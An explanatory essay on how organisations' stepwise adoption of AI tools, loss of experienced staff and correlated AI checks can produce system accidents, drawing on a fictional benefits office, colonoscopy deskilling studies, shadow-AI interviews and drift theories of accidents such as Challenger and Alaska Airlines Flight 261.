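# How gradual dependence on AI can produce failures that no single deployment causes

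## What it means for a failure to have no single cause

Organisations tend to adopt artificial intelligence in small steps. For example, they buy a tool that sorts the post, then one that drafts letters, then one that checks the drafts. The people who approve each tool usually look for ways it could fail by itself, but a different risk builds up across the steps. After some years, an organisation may rely on many such tools and have lost the people and habits that used to catch mistakes. A disturbance it would once have handled in an afternoon can then do serious harm. Researchers who study industrial and transport disasters have described accidents of this general kind since the 1970s, but they disagree about how common such accidents are and whether anyone can predict them.

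### A benefits office

In a fictional example, a regional office pays housing support to 60,000 households. In the first year, it buys an AI system that sorts incoming letters into queues. Clerks compare its choices with their own on 2,000 letters and find that it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other, so the director approves it. The next spring, the office adds a system that drafts decisions on claims, after senior caseworkers check several hundred drafts against the rulebook and find fewer mistakes than their colleagues make. The office then adds a system to check the drafts, which catches nine in ten of the errors that testers plant in them. In the third year, another system starts summarizing each month's complaints in two pages for managers, and the complaints staff judge the summaries fair. During this time, the office does not replace caseworkers who retire or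 leave, because those who remain keep up easily.

Then the government passes a two-line amendment that raises the monthly limit on part-time earnings from £150 to £200. Every long-serving caseworker knew that, under the old rules, only earnings above the limit reduced a payment. The new wording omits this, and the drafting system interprets it to mean that all earnings count once a claimant passes the limit. A claimant who earns £210 a month now loses £210 of support instead of £10.

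The checking system runs on the same underlying model, so it reads the two lines the same way and passes the drafts. When claimants complain, the summaries list their letters under "disagrees with amount", which is the largest heading every month, so managers see nothing unusual. The sorting system has sent each letter to the correct queue, so no clerk opens forty of them in one morning and notices that they are all about earnings. The caseworkers who would have spotted the mistake at a glance have left. Five months pass before a tribunal judge queries one of the decisions. By then the office has underpaid 3,000 households, and some have lost their homes.

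A *deployment* is one decision to use one AI system for one purpose, which somebody assesses and approves on its own. The office made four such decisions. A *component failure* happens when a part does not meet its specification. The sorting system would have had one if it had begun to lose letters. A *system accident* is a loss that arises from how parts interact, even when each part works as specified. The *safety margin* is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it causes harm.

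The benefits office's margin for error shrank for three years without a single wrong payment. Before the first deployment, when a caseworker misread a rule, the mistake affected only their own files. A colleague, who had learned the rules separately, checked those files, and someone read every complaint. By the third year, one misreading could affect every file, and the only remaining check was likely to repeat it. Safety researchers call this slow loss of margin "drift". Dependence is the office's growing inability to do the work without its tools.

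Removing any one of the four deployments might have prevented the loss, yet each had passed the test the office used to approve it. Without the drafting system, caseworkers would have gone on applying the limit as they always had. A human checker might have queried the drafts, and a manager reading raw complaints or a clerk opening the post might have noticed the run of earnings cases. Any of them could also have missed the problem, since tired people overlook patterns too.

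One objection to the second half of the claim is that the drafting system got a rule wrong, which most people would call a defect. In the everyday sense it was one. But the office tested the drafts against the rules then in force and accepted an error rate no worse than its staff's, and the system would pass that test again today. The objector can reply that the test was therefore a poor one, and that whoever designed it, or whoever failed to repeat it when the rule changed, made an identifiable wrong decision. This is a strong reply, and much of the dispute about accidents like this is over whether it is right. But it doesn't explain most of the damage, because the same misreading would have led to only a week of corrections if the checker had been built differently or two experienced staff had stayed.

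### Addition and interaction

Forty deployments are riskier than one for two reasons, which people often run together.

One reason is that small risks accumulate. If an organisation has 40 deployments, each with an independent 0.5% chance of serious failure in a year, the chance that all 40 get through the year is 0.995^40, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one serious failure. Every approval may have been sensible, because a 0.5% risk can be acceptable for a useful tool, but nobody agreed to the combined 18%. This kind of risk is at least easy to see, provided someone keeps a list of deployments and calculates the total. It is also easy to reduce. If engineers halve the failure rate of each system, the total falls to about 9.5%.

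The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Forty deployments form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and approving systems one at a time leaves all of these pairs unexamined. Most pairs never interact. A tool that plans the canteen menu, for example, is unlikely to combine with one that flags fraud. But if each pair had on average a 0.05% yearly chance of producing serious harm together, a tenth of the figure for a single system, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 32%. The 0.05% is invented, and the real figure would be very hard to measure, but the growth in pairs doesn't depend on it. Doubling the deployments to 80 roughly quadruples the pairs, to 3,160. Counting only pairs is also a simplification. The loss at the benefits office needed at least three of the systems, a change in the law and several retirements,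 and 40 deployments contain 9,880 groups of three.

Better components help much less here. The office could have improved its checking system until it caught 99 planted errors in 100, and the system would still have passed the earnings mistake, because testers plant errors they already recognise as errors. The director may also have reasoned that if one draft in a hundred is wrong and the checker misses one wrong draft in ten, only one decision in a thousand goes out wrong. That multiplication is valid only if the two systems tend to go wrong on different cases, and on the earnings rule they went wrong on the same ones.

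### One approval at a time

Most firms are still far from having 40 deployments. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Among those with 250 or more employees, the figure was 49%. The average adopter used only 1.6 kinds of AI technology, though a language model counts as one kind however many jobs a firm uses it for. A separate government survey found that 32% of UK businesses used AI, double the previous year's figure. Only 14% rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. In the United States, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October 2026, up from roughly 30% in February, according to official data charted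 by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

These figures depend heavily on who is asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Employers may not count all the tools their staff use. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that reported using it, and suggested that some employees pick up tools independently. A deployment that begins this way may have had no approval at all.

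Some large public bodies passed 40 uses of AI long ago, at least in their inventories. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits and runs hospitals for military veterans, listed 367 of them and classed 215 as "high-impact". Those 367 uses make 67,161 pairs. The number of pairs in live operation is probably far lower, since Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 of the 3,611 uses as deployed or piloted.

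The federal rules also show that approval normally covers one system at a time. A high-impact use must meet minimum risk-management practices to operate, FedScoop reports. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists the requirements as testing, an assessment of the system's effect on people's rights, an independent review, monitoring, and a way to appeal unfavourable decisions. These are serious duties, but the benefits office could have completed the testing, assessment and review for each of its four tools and found nothing wrong. An appeal did expose the error, but only after five months.

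Security researchers have noticed the same gap. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that work on AI in critical infrastructure usually sorts risks by type of attack, stage of the system's life or asset at stake, and so misses how problems spread from one system to the next. They illustrate this with a hypothetical electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on a source that an attacker has corrupted. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching step, a hurried operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the bad information. Unlike this scenario, the failure at the benefits office required no attacker, only a two-line amendment.

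Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe failures closer to the benefits office's. They argue that the most neglected AI failures look like ordinary operation, arise across several components and people, build up over time, and weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The last property matters most for the office, where the tools that made the error possible had also left fewer staff who could have recognised it. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a way of organising the problem but do not estimate how often it occurs.

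### Incubation periods and normal accidents

The idea that harm can build up for years before anything visible happens comes from Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied public inquiries into three disasters and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. Turner called these years the "incubation period". Events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate, and people overlook or misread them until some trigger brings them together. Turner thought that the nature of the last error hardly matters by then.

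Two details of Turner's theory closely fit the benefits office. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, reproduces the list of features common to the three inquiries, which includes neglect of complaints from outsiders. Turner also held that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster without the resources of a large organisation behind it. An error that enters near the centre of a hierarchy is processed as efficiently as a legitimate instruction, and at the benefits office this produced thousands of wrong decisions.

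In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in systems with very many interacting parts, small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody expected. He also argued that when one step follows another with little slack ("tight coupling"), operators cannot step in before the damage is done. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable, however good its conventional safety devices are.

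Perrow's standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Downer (2010) retells in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. Backup valves were shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were shut. A relief valve then malfunctioned while its indicator gave a false reading. Each of these faults was unremarkable alone, but they were still faults, so Perrow's version of a system accident is a little weaker than one in which every part works as specified. The stronger version appears in later engineering work, above all Nancy Leveson's accident model STAMP, which treats losses as failures to enforce limits on a system's behaviour. The benefits office example falls between the two, because three other systems, each doing its job, let one misreading spread.

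The two sociologists differ on whether anyone could have seen the failure coming. Turner holds that a disaster has warnings that people could in principle have heeded. On Perrow's theory, as Downer reads it, the small faults look no different beforehand from the thousands of harmless irregularities in any working plant, and people can identify them only in hindsight. The benefits office partly supports both accounts. Before the amendment, anyone could have found out that the drafting and checking systems shared a model, but little distinguished that fact from many others about the office's software, which fits Perrow. After the amendment, warnings arrived in every delivery of post, which fits Turner. The office was also not tightly coupled, since it had five months in which to step in and did not use them, so Turner's account fits better than Perrow's on that point.

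Perrow's categories have also drawn criticism. The second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, objects that "complexity" and "coupling" are hard to apply in practice and may not be separate properties. Perrow made modest claims about how often system accidents happen. In passages that *Barry Turner* quotes, he attributes most accidents in risky systems to one major, preventable failure, and only a "substantial minority" to interactions between small failures. Writing later about disasters in particular, he expected only a few to be system accidents and attributed the great majority to organisational and social causes.

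## What counts as dependence on AI

*Dependence* is the degree to which people could not keep a function going acceptably, in the time available, if they lost the AI system or it went wrong. A function is a job the organisation has to get done, such as deciding claims. By its third year, nobody at the benefits office knew how much of the work the staff could still do without AI. The director knew how accurate each tool was and how many cases went through it, but neither number shows what would happen if the tool stopped.

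### The removal test

An organization can measure its dependence on an AI system by removing the system, in practice or hypothetically, and counting the work that people could still do. If V cases arrive each day and staff can decide H of them by hand, dependence is 1 − H/V. Suppose an office uses AI to decide all 200 cases that arrive each day, and its staff could decide 60 by hand. Its dependence is 1 − 60/200 = 0.7, a shortfall of 140 cases a day.

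The answer depends on what "acceptably" and "in the time available" mean. Staff might get through 100 cases a day by skipping checks, but the extra 40 don't count if the decisions fall below the standard the office owes claimants. A one-day outage leaves a backlog of 140 cases, which the office can clear in 14 working days if it can decide ten extra cases a day. A six-week outage leaves 4,200. The 70% figure also combines urgent and non-urgent cases. If only 40 of the 200 come from people about to lose their homes, staff can decide those first, so the office doesn't depend on the system for urgent claims.

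Dependence can grow while the AI stays the same. Suppose that when the office bought the system, its 15 caseworkers could each decide ten cases a day by hand, enough to handle the 150 claims that arrived daily. Over the next three years, some caseworkers left, the others got slower at manual work for lack of practice, and more people applied.

| What changed | Cases staff could decide by hand | Cases arriving | Shortfall |
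|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (day of purchase) | 150 | 150 | 0% |
| Seven of the 15 caseworkers left | 80 | 150 | 47% |
| The other eight slowed from 10 cases a day to 7.5 | 60 | 150 | 60% |
| Claims rose to 200 a day | 60 | 200 | 70% |

An accuracy test would have given the same result at every row.

A system that makes unnoticed errors can do more damage than one that stops, because staff don't know to start working by hand. Suppose the AI begins to get ten of an office's 200 daily decisions wrong, and staff reread ten of the 200 each day. If they recognise every error they see, they will catch one after two or three days on average, by which time the office has made about 25 wrong decisions. If they have forgotten enough of the rules to recognise only one error in ten, they will take about 20 working days on average, and the office will make about 200 wrong decisions. Staff do the same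 amount of rereading in both cases. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends.

### Use, trust, bias and lock-in

Most surveys of AI in business measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. One firm might run every email through a language model, yet if the model disappeared, its emails would only be less polished. Another might use AI just once a month, to work out payroll taxes that nobody on its staff can now calculate. In a UK government survey, 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important. This is closer to a measure of dependence, but the ratings are opinions, and a manager who has never switched a tool off may be badly wrong about what would happen without it.

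Trust is an attitude, and either trust or dependence can exist without the other. A caseworker may distrust an AI drafting system but be unable to get through the day's cases without it. An engineer who trusts a design tool completely may still do the calculations by hand every Friday to stay in practice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect someone on the first morning with a new tool, when the whole office could still do the work by hand. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about a Polish study of the same name, distinguishes automation bias from *skill reallocation*. In skill reallocation, which is one way dependence grows, people gradually practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention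 to other tasks.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. An office without this gap can still be 70% dependent, because even a system that deserves full reliance can go offline.

Supplier lock-in, the difficulty of changing suppliers, is different from dependence on AI. An office with a ten-year contract is locked in, but it is hardly dependent if it also has a full staff of practised caseworkers. Being able to move between three suppliers in an afternoon removes lock-in, but the office would still be 70% short if all three failed together, which can happen when they build on the same model. A figure for dependence therefore means little unless readers know whether the tester removed one model, one supplier, or all AI.

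### Electricity and calculators

Electricity scores very high on the removal test because a modern hospital could do only a small part of its work without power. That is no reason for hospitals to stop using it, so dependence can't be a fault in itself, and one could reasonably object that depending on a reliable tool is simply progress. Van de Sande and colleagues take roughly this view, comparing medical AI with calculators and autopilot. They argue that reallocating skills becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

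The objection has more force because keeping people in practice can mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials of software that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. If a clinic with those rates switched the software off every Friday to maintain its doctors' skills, about eight in every hundred Friday patients would go home with an adenoma that the software might have helped the doctor find.

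The gain varies between hospitals, though. Zhou's own hospital tried such a system for three months, found a detection rate of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it. In the US veterans' hospitals, the software raised detection. Nearly 78% of the 124 doctors there who answered a survey liked using it, but a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

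The objection is right about calculators. Someone whose calculator breaks can take another from the drawer, and most people would notice if 12 × 9 came out as 10,800. The calculator will also work the same way next year. Losing electricity can do more harm, but a power cut is impossible to miss, and hospitals keep generators and test them. The benefits office's drafting system gave no outward sign when it went wrong, and the experienced caseworkers who could have served as a backup had retired. High dependence on a tool is acceptable when someone has prepared for its failure in proportion to the harm that failure would cause. A tool that tidies up meeting notes may need no preparation.

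### AI that arrives without a decision

The office in the table chose to buy its system, but dependence can also begin when staff start using a tool that nobody approved, or when a supplier adds AI to software an organisation already has. The best evidence on both comes from *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, of the companies and public bodies that run essential services. It draws on interviews between December 2025 and April 2026 with 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services.

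"Shadow AI" means AI that staff use outside the organisation's controls. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators described it as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. The remaining operator reported none, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. At the others, staff had often started using AI before any policy existed, and many continued using unapproved tools after their employer bought an official alternative. Slow budgeting was part of the reason. Some operators plan spending in four- or five-year cycles, so they had no money set aside for tools that appeared mid-cycle, while staff could already use free chatbots on their phones.

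The researchers describe three mechanisms by which this weakens an organisation's control. The first is "boundary bypass", in which staff paste documents into public chatbots and the data leaves the systems that the organisation monitors. The second is "unassessed capability expansion", in which AI features appear inside approved software, or staff use an approved tool for a purpose nobody assessed. Interviewees complained that suppliers switched features on themselves, mentioned AI only in the small print of an update, and changed the underlying model whenever they liked. The third is a loss of visibility when technically skilled staff get around the approval process. At one operator, staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

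A team could come to depend on a chatbot by using it to draft regulatory reports. The team finishes early, so its manager sets a shorter deadline for the next report. No record shows that the team uses the chatbot, so nobody plans for losing access to it.

The interviews don't show how often this happens. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues asked about awareness, use, risks and controls, but did not measure how much work staff could do without the tools. Interviewees mostly described drafting, research and help with coding, and none knew of staff secretly running autonomous AI agents. On that evidence, removing the tools would probably delay reports rather than interrupt the water supply. Interviewees also reported no major incidents. The smaller ones included a privacy breach in which someone shared code containing personal information. One operator's monitoring software flagged more than 1,300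 possible data leaks in a month. Senior managers may not know everything that happens on the front line, and they have some reason to describe their own organisations favourably, so the situation could be worse than they reported. It could also differ in hospitals and banks, which the researchers did not cover.

### Whether people lose the skill

Loss of skill is harder to observe than a new feature in a software update, because people seldom measure how well they work without a tool they normally use. Colonoscopy is an exception because clinics routinely record the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

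Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then ran only on some days, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them.

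But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, a gap Zhou considers important. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as would tend to happen if those early figures had been partly luck.

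Two of the study's other results fit poorly with a simple loss of skill. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. With the software running, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another, that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in them have already lost some skill. In a reply printed after the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the researchers stress that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

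The closest thing to a rebuttal came from Norway in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a quicker measure that needs no laboratory. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations after the removal. Neither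 change was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as big as the Polish drop. The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and had months to get back into practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, an organisation is weakest just after a system fails, and it recovers only if it still employs people who once had the skill.

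A Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years points the same way as the Norwegian one. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who began with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, while those with low rates did not change. But most people improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the Japanese study found large adenomas and cancers more often without the software than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the detection rate is a poor measure of the skill that matters most to patients.

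There is little evidence in medicine of lost skill outside colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning generally, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. The drop from ten cases a day to 7.5 in the table is therefore an assumption that might not hold in a real office. The rest of the table doesn't depend on it. If the eight remaining caseworkers had kept all their skill, they could decide 80 of the 200 daily cases, and the shortfall would still be 60%.

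### The withdrawal of June 2026

Organisations rarely remove a working AI system to see what happens, but a US government order had that effect in June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Within about seven hours, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that they were gone. Customers regained access on about 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions without having explained them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

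Little is on record about what happened to the organisations that had been using the two models, but most probably lost very little. Anthropic had launched the models only three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), too little time for caseworkers to retire or skills to fade. Anthropic's other models also kept running, so customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The episode tested dependence on two particular models when that dependence was likely to be lowest, and it provides almost no evidence about dependence on AI in general.

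It is more informative about how much notice customers get. They had at most a few hours' warning, on a Friday evening, and no date for the models' return. An office that decides 200 cases a day with AI, but can manage only 60 by hand, would have built up a backlog of 1,680 cases over the next 12 working days if it had no other AI to use. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with new guardrails and limited access, so anyone who had tested it for a particular job in June had reason to test it again in July.

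## Drift and the argument over whether it explains accidents

The benefits office lost its experienced caseworkers a few at a time, and nobody decided that it should manage without them. Most of what researchers now say about this kind of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker. Their critics argue that people see a pattern of drift only after an accident, once they know which small changes to look for.

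### Three accounts of how margins shrink

Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, pictured an organisation's work as moving around a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke beyond one edge, staff have more work than they can bear beyond another, and people get hurt beyond the third. He argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that managers keep pressing for lower costs while workers keep looking for easier ways to do the job, and that both pressures tend to push work towards the edge where people get hurt. Safety campaigns push the other way only while someone keeps running them.

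Rasmussen thought that organisations with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because weakening one layer has no visible effect. If two sailors each check that a ferry's doors are shut, one of them can stop checking for months without anything going wrong. The danger depends on whether the other sailor has stopped too. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different departments and companies had influenced how much equipment and freight and how many passengers it carried, which ports it served and how fast it had to leave them. Each was trying to work cheaply, and none could easily see what the rest had done. Rasmussen argued that in these conditions a normal variation in one person's behaviour can set off an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

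Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports that the designers had intended the joints never to fail, but O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because engineers kept trying fixes and the shuttle kept returning safely. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but lacked the data to persuade the managers.

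Vaughan worked through the documents on the Challenger launch and concluded that nobody had broken a rule or taken a risk they understood to be deadly, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book. This contradicted a common explanation that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. She described a process she called the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that the warnings were also less obvious then than they look now, because many shuttle parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission and damaged O-rings did not stand out.

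In 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, after the fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had partly failed, and the controllers on a radar plane communicated poorly with the pilots. Snook, a former military engineer who wrote about the accident, used the term *practical drift* for the "slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People find a way of working that suits their own task, and repetition makes it normal. This becomes more dangerous when several groups drift separately, because none of them can then use the written procedure to predict what the others will do.

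### Dekker and Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker, who has written most about "drift into failure", often cites the example of an Alaska Airlines MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail depended on a jackscrew, a threaded rod that a motor turns inside a nut. The nut's thread wore away until it no longer held, and the pilots lost control.

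Grease slows this wear. In the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker traces how the interval grew.

| Year | Hours between greasings | Increase on the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 | – |
| 1985 | 700 | at least 100% |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
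| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (every eight months) | 59% |

A longer interval between greasings makes a single lapse much more serious. Mechanics greasing a jackscrew every 300 hours would have to miss 16 greasings in a row for it to go 5,100 hours without fresh grease, but with a 2,550-hour interval they would have to miss only one. Dekker notes that the jackscrew from the crash may have gone more than 5,000 hours without grease.

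The airline also measured wear less often. Mechanics measure wear by checking "end play", the distance the nut can move against the screw. The manufacturer had recommended a check every 3,600 hours, but by 1996 the airline's interval had reached about 9,550. In September 1997, mechanics measured the end play on the aircraft that later crashed at 0.040 inches, exactly the limit. A second check gave a lower figure, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part. Judging by the airline's usual rate of flying, the aircraft flew roughly another 8,900 hours before the crash, and the manufacturer's interval would have required two more checks in that time.

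Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists five features of drift, which he also finds in the spread of a pricing formula before the 2008 financial crisis. Flight 261 has all five:

- **Scarcity and competition.** Aircraft earn nothing while mechanics work on them.
- **Small steps.** The greasing interval rose in five stages over about 30 years.
- **Sensitivity to early conditions.** Designers in the 1960s gave the aircraft one jackscrew, where an earlier model had two.
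- **Unruly technology.** After only a year of flying, airlines reported much faster wear than the manufacturer had predicted.
- **Help from the protective structure.** Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators kept revising the guidance on maintenance, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the airline's longer intervals.

The last feature is Dekker's main addition. In Snook's case, people departed from the written rules, while at Alaska Airlines the rules changed. An auditor who compared daily practice with the rulebook might have found the problem in northern Iraq, but at Alaska Airlines would have found that the 2,550-hour interval was approved. Vaughan's case would have been harder still to audit, because the change was in the engineers' judgement of how much damage was tolerable.

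### The argument in four steps

The four writers disagree about details, but their accounts support roughly the same argument:

1. People can see what a change saves, but they cannot see how much safety margin it uses up.
2. They compare each change with recent practice and lose sight of the original standard.
3. When no accident follows, they conclude that the change was safe.
4. The margin therefore shrinks until an ordinary disturbance causes an accident.

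The claim about invisible margins is often true, but it depends on what people choose to measure. End play directly measures how much thread has worn away. Dekker reports that nobody required mechanics to record it and that the manufacturer showed no interest in the numbers. The readings were also poor. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, found possible errors of up to 0.030 inches, almost as wide as the whole permitted range of 0.003 to 0.040 (*Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261*, 2003). Still, with a record of many readings from many aircraft, the airline might have seen the trend that one reading could not show.

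The greasing intervals fit the second step less well than Dekker suggests. He describes each extension as only an increment away from the previous norm, but the interval at least doubled by 1985 and grew by 59% in 1996. The 1996 change also replaced a limit in flight hours with one in months. People could have noticed changes of that size without remembering the 1960s figure. A defender of Dekker could answer that the original figure had lost its authority because industry committees had revised their guidance several times based on experience. Revising a standard that way is sensible if the experience is informative, but a run of safe flights may not be.

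Twenty-four shuttle flights returned safely before Challenger's last launch. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The safe flights were some evidence that the risk was lower, but far from proof. An engineer who began by thinking that a risk of 1 in 25 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 were equally likely should, after 24 safe flights, lower the probability of the 1 in 25 figure from 50% to 28%. A count of safe landings also leaves out the 14 flights with damaged O-rings, which were evidence of danger.

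The last step does not follow from the other three. Margins can also stop shrinking or grow, for example when managers tighten the rules after an accident elsewhere. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, whom *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, thinks that variation in people's work normally leads to a "drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. Dekker agrees that drift need not end in failure. How ordinary the final disturbances were is also debatable. A missed or ineffective greasing is ordinary, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dry residue had plugged the grease passage to the thread. But Challenger launched on an unusually cold day. A safer conclusion is that organisations under steady pressure to save money tend to lose margins they do not measure, though a few famous accidents can't establish how often this happens.

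### Hindsight and the missing comparisons

Anyone who searches an organisation's records after an accident will find rules that people relaxed, as two of the drift theorists have themselves pointed out. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. He added that this makes it easy for investigators to find someone to blame. Dekker has written that there may be as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents. An airline has many maintenance intervals, and Dekker tells the history of the one for the jackscrew because that part failed.

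Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that accidents are a poor way to test theories. Accidents are rare and complicated, so each one can be interpreted in too many ways, and investigators have filtered the evidence before researchers see it. They also argue that researchers can't learn what made an accident unusual by studying only that accident.

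A defender of drift can reply that the evidence often dates from before the accident. Vaughan used NASA's own documents, and the airline set its greasing intervals years before the crash. Knowing the outcome did not change those numbers, but it did determine which numbers Dekker looked at. The records can show that the jackscrew's margin shrank, but not that shrinking margins are more common at airlines that crash than at airlines that don't.

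For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 companies have drifted, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious accident. A researcher reads the ten accident reports and finds drift in eight of them. The accident rate is 1% both among the 800 companies that had drifted (eight accidents) and among the 200 that had not (two accidents). Drift therefore makes no difference in this example, even though finding it in eight of ten reports looks like strong evidence that it is dangerous.

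Finding drift in more places doesn't show that it causes accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, from nuclear power to healthcare. Researchers would find these signs if normalization caused accidents, but they would also find them if nearly every organisation normalized some deviance and most came to no harm.

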